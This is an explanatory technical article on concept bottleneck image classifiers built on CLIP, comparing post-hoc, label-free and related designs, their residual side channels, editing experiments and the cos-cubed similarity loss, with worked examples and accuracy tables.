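# Label-free and post-hoc concept bottleneck models built on CLIP: how they are designed and how accurate they are

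## What a concept bottleneck is and what CLIP changed

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores its input on each of a list of named concepts, such as "red head" or "long beak", and then predicts the class from those scores. The scores form the bottleneck because the second step receives no other information about the input. An ordinary neural network for image classification instead goes from pixels to a class through layers of numbers that individually have no agreed meaning, which is why researchers call it a black box.

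Researchers built concept bottleneck classifiers for faces and animals in 2009, but networks trained directly from image to label soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach with modern networks and gave it its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Since 2022, many designs have dropped the human concept labels that the 2020 model needed, mostly by using CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space. New designs were still appearing in November 2026, including the one in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026).

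### The original model

When a concept bottleneck model classifies a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, a neural network called the backbone first turns the image x into an embedding f(x), a list of several hundred or more numbers. The next layer turns the embedding into one score per concept, such as a high score for "red head" and a low one for "yellow belly". The final layer computes a weighted sum of those scores for each species and predicts the species with the largest sum. If "red head" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for the woodpecker, it adds 3 to the woodpecker's total. A person can list these contributions to see which concepts determined the prediction.

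A person can also change the concept scores. Suppose the bird's head is in shadow and the model scores "red head" too low. Someone who can see the red can overwrite that score, and the final layer then recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention, and they simulated it by using the dataset's labels as the expert's corrections. On knee X-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected. The bird result is optimistic because it assumes that the expert never errs and that all birds of one species share the same attributes.

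A third attraction was that bottleneck models made fewer errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept like wing colour, so a bottleneck model sees it against many backgrounds during training and is less likely to confuse the concept with the background.

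Two things limited the model. The first was the work of labeling, because the training data must record which concepts are present in every image. The bird photographs come from a dataset called CUB. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how crowdworkers answered 28 questions about each of its 11,788 images, covering 312 yes-or-no attributes. That is about 330,000 answers for a small dataset. Asking the same number of questions per image for ImageNet, a standard collection with over a million training images, would require some 36 million answers, and questions about beaks would not apply to most of its classes.

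The answers were also noisy, because each came from a single worker without expertise in birds, and one worker might see a red belly where another saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The resulting labels describe species more than individual photographs. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them.

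The second obstacle was accuracy. On CUB the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test images. The bottleneck models did worse, by an amount that depended on how Koh and colleagues trained them:

- In the independent version, the final layer learns from the true concept labels (24.0% error).
- In the sequential version, it learns from the concept scores that the first part has already learned to produce (24.3%).
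- In the joint version, both parts train together on a weighted sum of the two errors, so the concept scores can shift to suit the classes (19.9%).

The joint version closes most of the gap, but its concept scores can stop measuring the concepts they are named after. This happened when Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels too little weight in a joint model for X-rays, and replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a bottleneck works as intended, especially in models that have no concept labels to keep the scores tied to the named concepts.

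On the X-rays, the joint and sequential models had slightly lower error than the ordinary network, so a bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy. But *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) both start from the same two complaints, that concept labels are rarely available and that bottleneck models are often less accurate than unrestricted ones. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the accuracy gap is largest on complex datasets.

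One way to reduce labeling and training would be to look for the concepts inside a network that is already trained. Koh and colleagues also tried this, training linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations. The classifiers got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, and Koh and colleagues concluded that it helps to train on the concepts from the start. Their test still needed concept labels, and the network had been trained only to tell bird species apart.

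### What CLIP adds

OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector of the same length d. During training, CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch, and training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. This places images and text in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it.

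The measure of similarity is a dot product. With E_I for the image encoder, E_T for the text encoder and both outputs scaled to length one, an image x and a phrase t have the similarity

E_I(x) · E_T(t)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. This is enough to classify images without any further training. One embeds the sentence "A photo of a {label}." for each class name and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image.

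The phrase can describe any concept, not just name a class. If the phrase is "a red head", the dot product scores that concept on any image, without any labelled examples of red heads. A list of a thousand phrases gives a thousand scores per image, and adding a phrase takes one more pass through the text encoder. Computing these scores replaces the labelling that had limited concept bottlenecks to a few datasets.

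However, CLIP's output is weaker than a crowdworker's yes-or-no label, because a cosine has no built-in threshold above which the concept is present. Its quality also varies with the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues judge that CLIP captures everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but is less reliable on specialised ones such as the blue-whitish veil, a pattern that dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma.

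How designers can use these scores depends on the backbone. If the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, the text embedding of a phrase is already in the same space as f(x) and can serve directly as the concept's direction. If the backbone is another network, its embeddings don't share a space with CLIP's text embeddings, so designers can only use CLIP's scores on the training images as targets for training a new layer.

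### Notation

The symbols below mostly follow Oikarinen and colleagues. The backbone turns an image x into an embedding f(x) with d numbers. There are M concepts and K classes. Where the concept bottleneck layer is linear, it is a matrix W_c with M rows and d columns, and the concept scores are

s(x) = W_c f(x)

Each row of W_c belongs to one concept. The final layer is a matrix W_F with K rows and M columns, plus one constant per class, written together as b_F. The class scores are

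z(x) = W_F s(x) + b_F

and the model predicts the class with the largest entry in z(x). The number in row k and column j of W_F is the weight of concept j for class k. An explanation of a single decision lists these weights multiplied by the image's concept scores.

CLIP's embeddings have 512 numbers in its ViT-B versions, 768 in ViT-L/14 and 1,024 in the version built on ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and ended up with 128 concepts. With d = 1,024, M = 128 and K = 10, W_c holds 131,072 numbers and W_F only 1,280. A person who wants to know how the model decides reads W_F and has to trust that W_c measures the named concepts.

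A linear probe is the same kind of classifier without the middle step. It multiplies f(x) by a K × d matrix and adds a constant per class, learning both the matrix and the constants from labelled images while the backbone stays frozen. The usual recipe, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is logistic regression with a search over the strength of the penalty on large weights. Although the probe is linear, it counts as a black box because its weights apply to embedding dimensions that have no names.

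The black-box baseline is the classifier without named concepts that a bottleneck model has to match. For designs built on CLIP, it is usually a linear probe on the same backbone. This comparison is clean because both models take the same f(x) as input and differ only in the route through the concepts. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, use a linear probe on all eleven of their datasets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use one for some datasets, but their baseline on CUB is an existing network trained on that dataset. Koh and colleagues compared against a network trained end to end.

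### Four choices in every design

Designers of this type of model must choose how to score each concept, where to get the list of concepts, how to shorten that list, and how to weight the concepts that remain. Most later work adopts or reacts against the choices made in three early designs. Post-hoc CBM (Yuksekgonul et al.) projects a frozen embedding onto concept vectors. Label-free CBM (Oikarinen et al.) learns a layer that reproduces CLIP's concept scores. LaBo (Yang et al.) uses CLIP's scores directly and initializes the concept weights from a language model's output.

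| Choice | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | Projection onto a concept vector | Linear layer taught by CLIP | CLIP dot product |
| Source of the list | Labelled example images or ConceptNet | GPT-3, asked for features of each class | GPT-3, asked for sentences about each class |
| Cutting it down | Limit to five ConceptNet relations | Five successive filters | Greedy search for distinctive and varied concepts |
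| Weights | Sparse linear layer | Sparse linear layer | Softmax weights with a language-model start |

ConceptNet is an open database of everyday relations, such as "a cat has whiskers". GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a sparse layer, most weights are exactly zero, so each class depends on few concepts. The softmax in LaBo makes all weights positive and normalises them.

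The choices are partly independent. A designer could use GPT-3's concepts in a post-hoc CBM, or apply LaBo's selection method before label-free CBM's learned layer. A difference in accuracy between two published models can therefore come from any of the four rows, or from the backbone.

### The datasets

Five image collections recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
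- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about half of them for training, and is the only one of the five with concept labels for every image.
- Places365 has 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or windmill, and 1,803,460 training images in the standard version that Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018), in *Places*, describe.
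- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, and about 1.28 million training images.

Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset of bird photographs, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet's, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images. The same goes for any network pretrained on images from Flickr, where the bird photographs came from. Such an overlap could raise the accuracy of both a bottleneck model and a linear probe on the same backbone, so the gap between them is safer to interpret than either figure alone.

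## Projecting a frozen embedding onto concept vectors

Post-hoc CBM converts a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the network frozen as the backbone and add a small linear final layer and a vector for each concept. A concept vector is a direction in the embedding space, with d numbers like the embedding itself. An image gets a high score for "stripes" if its embedding extends far in the stripes direction. Adding a concept requires finding its direction and refitting the final layer.

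### Finding the vectors

To find the direction for "stripes", Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 pairs of images, each with one striped image and one without stripes. They run the images through the backbone and train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the embeddings. The SVM fits the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The concept vector is the normal to that boundary, meaning it is at right angles to it, and points towards the images with stripes. Kim and colleagues introduced this technique in 2018 and called the result a concept activation vector.

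The example images can come from outside the task's training set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts, such as "dog", "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness", from Broden, an image dataset with concept labels. For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset. Reusing existing examples saves labelling, but a vector learned from one kind of image may fit another kind poorly.

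On CUB, "Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" used the bird attributes of the training images, which allowed a comparison with the older type of bottleneck from Koh and colleagues. Trained on the same frozen backbone, the older type needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to match the post-hoc model. With annotations for every training image, it reached 62.9% accuracy, against 58.8% for the post-hoc model.

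If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, a designer can use CLIP's text embedding of a word such as "stripes" as the concept vector, without the example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept phrases from ConceptNet, using 206 for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

A designer still needs example images for each concept when the backbone has no matching text encoder, as with a hospital's own lesion classifier. In the post-hoc CBM paper, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used only concept vectors learned from images for the three of six datasets where the backbone was not CLIP.

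### What a score measures

With c_i for the vector of concept i and ‖c_i‖ for its length, the score of an image x is

s_i(x) = f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²

The score for concept i is the signed length of the projection of f(x) onto c_i, divided by the length of c_i. Row i of W_c is therefore c_i divided by its squared length. These rows stay fixed, and training on the labelled images updates only the sparse final layer.

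For skin lesions, the resulting weights agree with medical knowledge. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks have the largest weights for "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks count towards "benign". Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a weight may not reflect the causal effect of its concept, partly because concepts interact.

Overlap between concepts also affects how to read the scores. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, f = (3, 4), and there are two concepts with the vectors c1 = (1, 0) and c2 = (1, 1). The scores are

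s1 = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 1 = 3

s2 = (3 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 3.5

The embedding (3, 4) equals −1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1), so its coordinates in terms of the two concept vectors are −1 and 4. Using the scores 3 and 3.5 as the amounts of each concept instead gives 3 × (1, 0) + 3.5 × (1, 1) = (6.5, 3.5). The scores differ from the coordinates because the two vectors share part of their direction, and each score counts the shared part in full. Scores and coordinates agree only when the concept vectors are at right angles.

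The vectors for related concepts are unlikely to be at right angles. If c1 stands for "animal" and c2 for "dog", the score of 3 for "animal" comes partly from the image showing a dog. This is reasonable for a measure of similarity, because a picture of a dog does show an animal, but it is misleading if someone treats the scores as separate ingredients of the image. The choice between scores and coordinates mainly affects what an explanation means, because a linear final layer can produce the same class scores from either by using different weights, as long as no concept vector is a linear combination of the others.

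It is unclear what the coordinate of −1, a negative amount of "animal", could mean. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) avoids this problem by allowing only coefficients of zero or more. The resulting combinations of concept vectors form a cone. In the example, (3, 4) lies outside the cone of c1 and c2, and the nearest point inside it is 3.5 times c2 with none of c1. The paper includes post-hoc CBM in this framework as a method that takes its directions from a ready-made concept bank. However, the framework's general formula passes the scores through a function that keeps them positive, whereas the scores in the original post-hoc CBM can be negative.

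### Rebuilding the embedding from concepts

PCBM-ReD, a design that Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, present, replaces the scores with coordinates. It writes each CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of concept vectors and uses the weights of that sum as concept scores. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of the training images. This is a network that learns a set of directions, a few of which add up to roughly any given embedding.
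2. For each direction, collect the 20 images that activate it most. A vision-language model describes these images, and a language model proposes ten phrases for what they have in common. The language model then rates the phrases from 1 to 10, and only those above 6 remain.
3. Select phrases one at a time, always taking the one whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of a sample of image embeddings. Phrases that add no new direction drop out.
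4. Decompose each image's embedding with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the concept vector that best matches the embedding, subtracts what that vector explains, and looks for the best match to the remainder. It refits all the coefficients after each pick and stops at a set number of concepts.
5. Discard whatever remains and train a linear classifier on the rebuilt embedding.

In the example with f = (3, 4), matching pursuit with one concept selects c2 with a coefficient of 3.5. The rebuilt embedding is (3.5, 3.5), and PCBM-ReD discards the remainder, (−0.5, 0.5). With two concepts, the coefficients are −1 and 4, and there is no remainder.

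The last step still yields a concept bottleneck. If v_k is the classifier's weight vector for class k and w_j is the coefficient of concept j, the class score is

v_k · (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + …) + b_k = w_1 (v_k · c_1) + w_2 (v_k · c_2) + … + b_k

Each coefficient w_j acts as the score for concept j, and v_k · c_j acts as that concept's weight for class k. Gong and colleagues initialize v_k to CLIP's text embedding of "This is a photo of" followed by the class name. Before training, the weight of "orange beak" for the class "puffin" is therefore the similarity between the text embeddings of "orange beak" and "This is a photo of puffin".

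With CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over eleven datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, it reached 70.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.1% for the probe. Accuracy was clearly lower when Gong and colleagues used CLIP similarities as concept scores instead of the coefficients.

On ImageNet and CUB, PCBM-ReD with ViT-L/14 slightly beat the linear probe, but the comparison is not quite like for like. The probe's figures come from Yang and colleagues, who used CLIP's image features from before the final projection into the shared space, while PCBM-ReD uses embeddings from after it.

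The gap to the probe is small because the decomposition is much less sparse than its name suggests. Gong and colleagues tune the number of non-zero coefficients per image, starting their search at 650. An embedding from ViT-L/14 has 768 numbers, so at most 768 concept vectors can be linearly independent. A weighted sum of 650 or more concept vectors can reproduce nearly the whole embedding, and a linear classifier on the result should perform about as well as one on the original.

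The zero-shot results, where the classifier uses only the class names, are consistent with this interpretation. Average accuracy was 69.73% with the rebuilt embeddings and 69.69% with the originals. But smaller bottlenecks also worked, with accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB almost levelling off at 300 concepts.

Explanations of a prediction show only the few concepts that contributed most. In a survey, 39 volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's top concepts higher than LaBo's, except for food, on whether they were visible in the image, described it faithfully and had a causal link to the class. The volunteers judged how plausible the top concepts were, so the survey doesn't show how much the hundreds of other concepts contributed to the decision. Some of the published examples are also odd. The top concept for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black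 and white stripes".

Gong and colleagues suggest a way to extend the method beyond CLIP. A language model would read image captions to decide which images contain a concept, and those images would serve as examples for computing a concept activation vector. This would bring back the step of labelling example images, which text vectors had made unnecessary.

### Accuracy with concepts alone

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested post-hoc CBM on six datasets. COCO-Stuff contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the task is to recognise 20 objects that often appear in a typical context, such as a wine glass on a dining table. HAM10000 and ISIC contain close-up photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions.

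| Dataset | Measure | Original model | Vectors from images | Vectors from CLIP text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| COCO-Stuff | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| CUB | Accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | – |
| HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | – |
| ISIC | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | – |

Mean average precision is high when the images that contain an object rank above those that don't. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

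The HAM10000 result is the most impressive in the table, because the model comes within 0.016 of the original with only eight concepts. But the task is a favourable one, since it has two classes and dermatologists already use these eight patterns to tell them apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the bottleneck used 170 general-purpose Broden concepts and lost 18 percentage points.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that post-hoc CBM also matches the original model on ISIC, but their table shows a drop from 0.821 to 0.736. On CUB the loss is small, but the backbone reaches only 61.2% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues. The loss may not be as small on a stronger backbone.

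Text vectors did better than image vectors on all three datasets that had both. On CIFAR-100 they recovered 8 of the 18 lost points. But the text version also had 527 concepts instead of 170, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had looked up those concepts for the dataset's own classes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a text embedding is a better vector for "stripes" than an SVM's normal. The experiment does show that a designer can get a larger and more relevant concept set without labelling any images, though this is still not enough to match a linear probe on CIFAR-100.

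### Adding a residual predictor

To recover the remaining accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a hybrid, PCBM-h. They first train the post-hoc CBM as usual and freeze it. Then they train a second linear classifier, the residual predictor, which reads the raw embedding and adds its output to the class scores:

z(x) = W_F s(x) + b_F + W_r f(x) + b_r

The second stage changes only W_r and b_r, so the concept weights stay the same as in the plain model. The concept part is trained first so that it learns as much as it can before the residual predictor could take over the prediction.

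With concept vectors derived from images, the hybrid came within about two points of the original model on all six datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 68.0% with image vectors and 69.1% with text vectors, compared with 70.1% for the original.

One objection is that the hybrid no longer has a bottleneck. Suppose the concepts contribute 5 points to "woodpecker" and 4 to "crow", and the residual predictor adds 0.5 to "woodpecker" and 2 to "crow". The model then predicts "crow" by 6 to 5.5, even though the concepts together favour "woodpecker".

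Since s(x) = W_c f(x), the hybrid's class scores equal (W_F W_c + W_r) f(x) plus a constant, which is a linear classifier on the raw embedding. When W_r can take any value, the hybrid can reproduce any linear probe whatever the concepts are, even if their names are nonsense. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reply first that a user can drop the residual predictor at any time and look at the concept part alone. That is true, but accuracy then falls back to the plain model's, from 69.1% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 with text vectors, so the user can't have both the higher accuracy and a complete explanation.

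The other reply is that the residual predictor mostly leaves correct predictions unchanged. In an appendix, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the plain model and the hybrid on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 concepts from labelled images. The models usually agreed when the plain model was confident. They disagreed mainly when its confidence was low and its prediction likely to be wrong, and according to the appendix, the hybrid's changes corrected mistakes.

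On CIFAR-100, the residual predictor raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, so it must have corrected the predicted class for at least 16% of the test images, or nearly a quarter of those the hybrid classified correctly. For these images, a list of concept contributions explains the class predicted from the concepts alone, which differs from the hybrid's final prediction.

The appendix also covers only two datasets, and neither test used text vectors. In the main text, Yuksekgonul and colleagues concede that the residual part may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest future work could limit it.

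### Editing the model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether people could repair a model by changing its concept weights. They built ten scenarios in which a class always appeared with a misleading concept during training. In one, every training image of a table also contained a dog, while the test images showed tables without dogs. An editor can set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and scale up the other weights to compensate. This edit needed no images and raised the plain model's average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%. Retraining on images from the test setting gave 85.9%.

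The same edits helped the hybrid less, raising its accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%. Deleting "dog" from the concept part does not delete it from W_r, where information about dogs can still count towards "table".

In a user study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers edited models for nine such scenarios without knowing what the misleading companion was. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to remove, taking 34 seconds per scenario on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

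In this study, the hybrid gained almost as much as the plain model, rising from 64.2% to 73.6%. The models used text vectors, so the concept part may have contributed more to the decision than in the first experiment. Together, the two results suggest that the harm from a residual predictor depends on how much of the prediction the concepts already account for.

### Measuring what a side channel does

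Later researchers use the term side channel for any path that lets information bypass the concepts, including the residual predictor. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how often a side channel changes the prediction by running each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel's output replaced by a value that does not depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same predicted class both times, so 100% means the side channel never changed a prediction.

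Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on photographs of celebrities and on sums of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where the concepts contain everything the task requires and some of the models could have ignored the side channel without losing accuracy. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs, the models relied less on the side channel, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. One model with a linear final layer went from 84.94% to 84.75% accuracy on the celebrity photographs, and its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair".

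PCBM-h fits their framework, but it was not among the five models. Its side channel is also weaker than theirs, because it is linear and is trained only after the concept part is frozen. The low scores therefore do not apply directly to PCBM-h. A closely related score measures how often PCBM-h makes the same prediction with and without its residual predictor. The CIFAR-100 accuracies limit this agreement to at most 84% with image vectors and about 91% with text vectors.

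In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead measure reliance by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate what share of a model's predictive power comes from the concepts. Randomly switching off the side channel during training raised this share and made corrections to the concepts more effective.

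Their experiment on clothing pictures shows the limits of such an average. Its eight concepts were so coarse that even a linear classifier given their true values identified only 60% of the items. The model reached 92.4% accuracy with a side channel and 57.1% without one. Kalampalikis and colleagues aimed for a concept share above one half, but the model still needed the side channel to classify roughly a third of the pictures.

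When a person corrects a concept score in PCBM-h, for example by raising the score for "red head", W_F s(x) changes but the residual term W_r f(x) does not, which could make corrections less effective than in the plain post-hoc model. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compared the two and found no significant difference. PCBM-h was slightly more accurate on average, and its accuracy rose about as steeply with each correction. But the plain model already responded poorly to corrections on the datasets used, so the test could not have shown much of a loss.

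*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) reports that models can benefit from corrections even when concept information has leaked into the residual, so a good response to corrections doesn't show that a model depends on its concepts. The paper proposes a harsher test that deliberately sets the concepts to wrong values. If the concept set is complete and the model depends on it, accuracy should drop to near chance. A model that stays well above chance must be getting its answer from the residual.

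*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that side channels can be harmless and are often necessary. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck gives up accuracy that users will want to keep. It also can't fully explain the task, because some of the relevant features are missing from its list. On this view, the useful question is whether the model still uses the concepts properly when it has another source of information.

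Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong predictions when all concepts are set to their true values. The main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The model with the side channel reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and responded well to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 that matched between two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, only 2.01 matched.

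This is good evidence that a side channel need not distort the weights of the named concepts. It is weaker evidence about individual predictions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the side channel must have changed many predictions to add 26 points of accuracy. The result is also little reassurance about PCBM-h, whose training includes no such term. Freezing the concept part protects its weights, but the residual predictor can still cancel the effect of correcting a concept.

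*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that adjusts the residual when someone corrects a concept. The model learns how the concept scores and the residual's numbers vary together across images, then shifts each residual number by the amount this relationship predicts. If a residual number tends to be high for birds with red heads, raising the "red head" score raises that number too. On versions of CUB and an animal dataset with most concepts removed, the model was more accurate than the competing designs, and correcting concepts still improved it. Like Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, this method needs a concept label for every training image, a requirement that post-hoc CBM was designed to remove.

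## Learning a layer that reproduces CLIP's concept scores

Label-free CBM removes the need for example images of each concept when the backbone does not come from CLIP, as with the hospital's lesion classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP to score every training image on every concept, then train a linear layer to predict those scores from the embeddings of any other image network.

### From CLIP's scores to concept neurons

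CLIP's dot products for N training images and M phrases form a matrix P with one row per image and one column per phrase. The column for "a red head" lists how well each training image matches that phrase. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 4,505 phrases, P holds about 5.8 billion scores.

The next step fits the concept bottleneck layer W_c. Oikarinen and colleagues call each of its outputs a neuron, and they call a neuron's values on all N training images its activation pattern. Training adjusts row j of W_c until neuron j's activation pattern resembles column j of P. The trained row is a concept vector in the backbone's space, as in post-hoc CBM, but it is learned from CLIP's graded scores on the whole training set instead of from 50 labelled pairs of images.

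CLIP is the teacher, meaning that its outputs serve as training targets for another model. After training, a prediction needs only the backbone, W_c and the final layer, so the model's concept scores for a new image can differ from CLIP's. If the backbone's embedding contains little information about head colour, no row of W_c can reproduce the "red head" column well.

Before fitting the final layer, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each neuron so that its activations on the training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2.7 for "a hat" is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Their ImageNet model gave this score to a picture of a strainer and predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting the score to 0 by hand changed the prediction to "strainer". Because a score of 0 is average, this edit isn't quite the same as marking the hat as absent.

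### The cos-cubed similarity

Training needs a measure of how closely a neuron's activation pattern q resembles its column p of P. Oikarinen and colleagues designed one that they call cos cubed:

1. Standardise both lists, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Raise every entry to the third power.
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting lists.

With p̄ and q̄ for the standardised lists and the cubes taken entry by entry, the formula is

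sim(p, q) = (p̄³ · q̄³) / (‖p̄³‖ ‖q̄³‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. The training loss is the negative sum of these similarities over all M concepts, so minimising it makes each neuron as similar to its column as possible.

Because of the standardisation, a neuron has to match only the pattern of CLIP's scores, not their actual values. This is useful because CLIP's cosine similarities are often below 0.3 even for good matches. Without the second step, the measure would be the ordinary correlation coefficient.

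Cubing gives much more weight to extreme entries. An image three standard deviations above the mean has an entry of 27 after cubing, while an image one standard deviation above it still has an entry of 1. Suppose that there are four training images, that only the fourth shows a red head, and that CLIP's scores have the pattern (−1, −1, 0, 2). Two candidate neurons compare with it as follows:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Cosine | Cosine after cubing |
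|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's scores | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Neuron A | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Neuron B | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

All three patterns already have a mean of 0. Dividing them by their standard deviations would not change the cosines, so the example omits that step.

Neuron A's dot product with CLIP's pattern is 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5, and both patterns have a squared length of 6, so their cosine is 5/6 = 0.83. Cubing turns CLIP's pattern into (−1, −1, 0, 8) and neuron A's into (−1, 0, −1, 8). Their dot product is now 65 and their squared lengths are both 66, so the cosine rises to 65/66 = 0.98. Neuron B's cubed pattern is (−3.375, −0.125, 1, 1), and its dot product with CLIP's is 11.5. Dividing by the two lengths, 3.66 and 8.12, gives a cosine of 0.39.

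Neuron A activates most strongly on the image with the red head, while neuron B activates just as strongly on an image without one. Ordinary cosine similarity gives the two neurons nearly the same score, but the cubed version gives neuron A a clearly higher one.

A drawback of cubing is that the loss gives a neuron little guidance on how to rank most images. In the example, neuron A ranks images 2 and 3 in the wrong order with almost no penalty. If CLIP's scores for a phrase followed a bell curve, about 95% of images would fall within two standard deviations of the mean. Those images would contribute 74% of the pattern's squared length before cubing but only 22% after. Cubing keeps the sign of each entry, so very low scores count as much as very high ones, but moderately low scores hardly count. The final layer still uses all the scores. For instance, when the bird model recognised a red-headed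 woodpecker, a low score for "a rosy breast" was among the reasons it displayed.

### The origin of the loss in CLIP-Dissect

The comparison of activation patterns with columns of P comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a tool for finding out what neurons in an ordinary trained network respond to. The user runs a set of images through the network and records a neuron's activations. CLIP scores the same images on a long list of words, and the tool labels the neuron with the word whose scores are most similar to its activations. Label-free CBM reverses this by starting with a word and training a neuron to match its CLIP scores.

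Oikarinen and Weng found that the choice of similarity function matters a great deal. They tested it on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the right label is known because each neuron stands for one class. The tool had to pick the correct name from the 1,000 class names, using one of four sets of images. Oikarinen and colleagues later ran the same test on cos cubed:

| Images used | Cosine | softWPMI | Cos cubed |
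|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 70.5% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet | 15.9% | 95.0% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 11.4% | 95.4% | 85.5% |
| Average | 10.4% | 76.8% | 63.3% |

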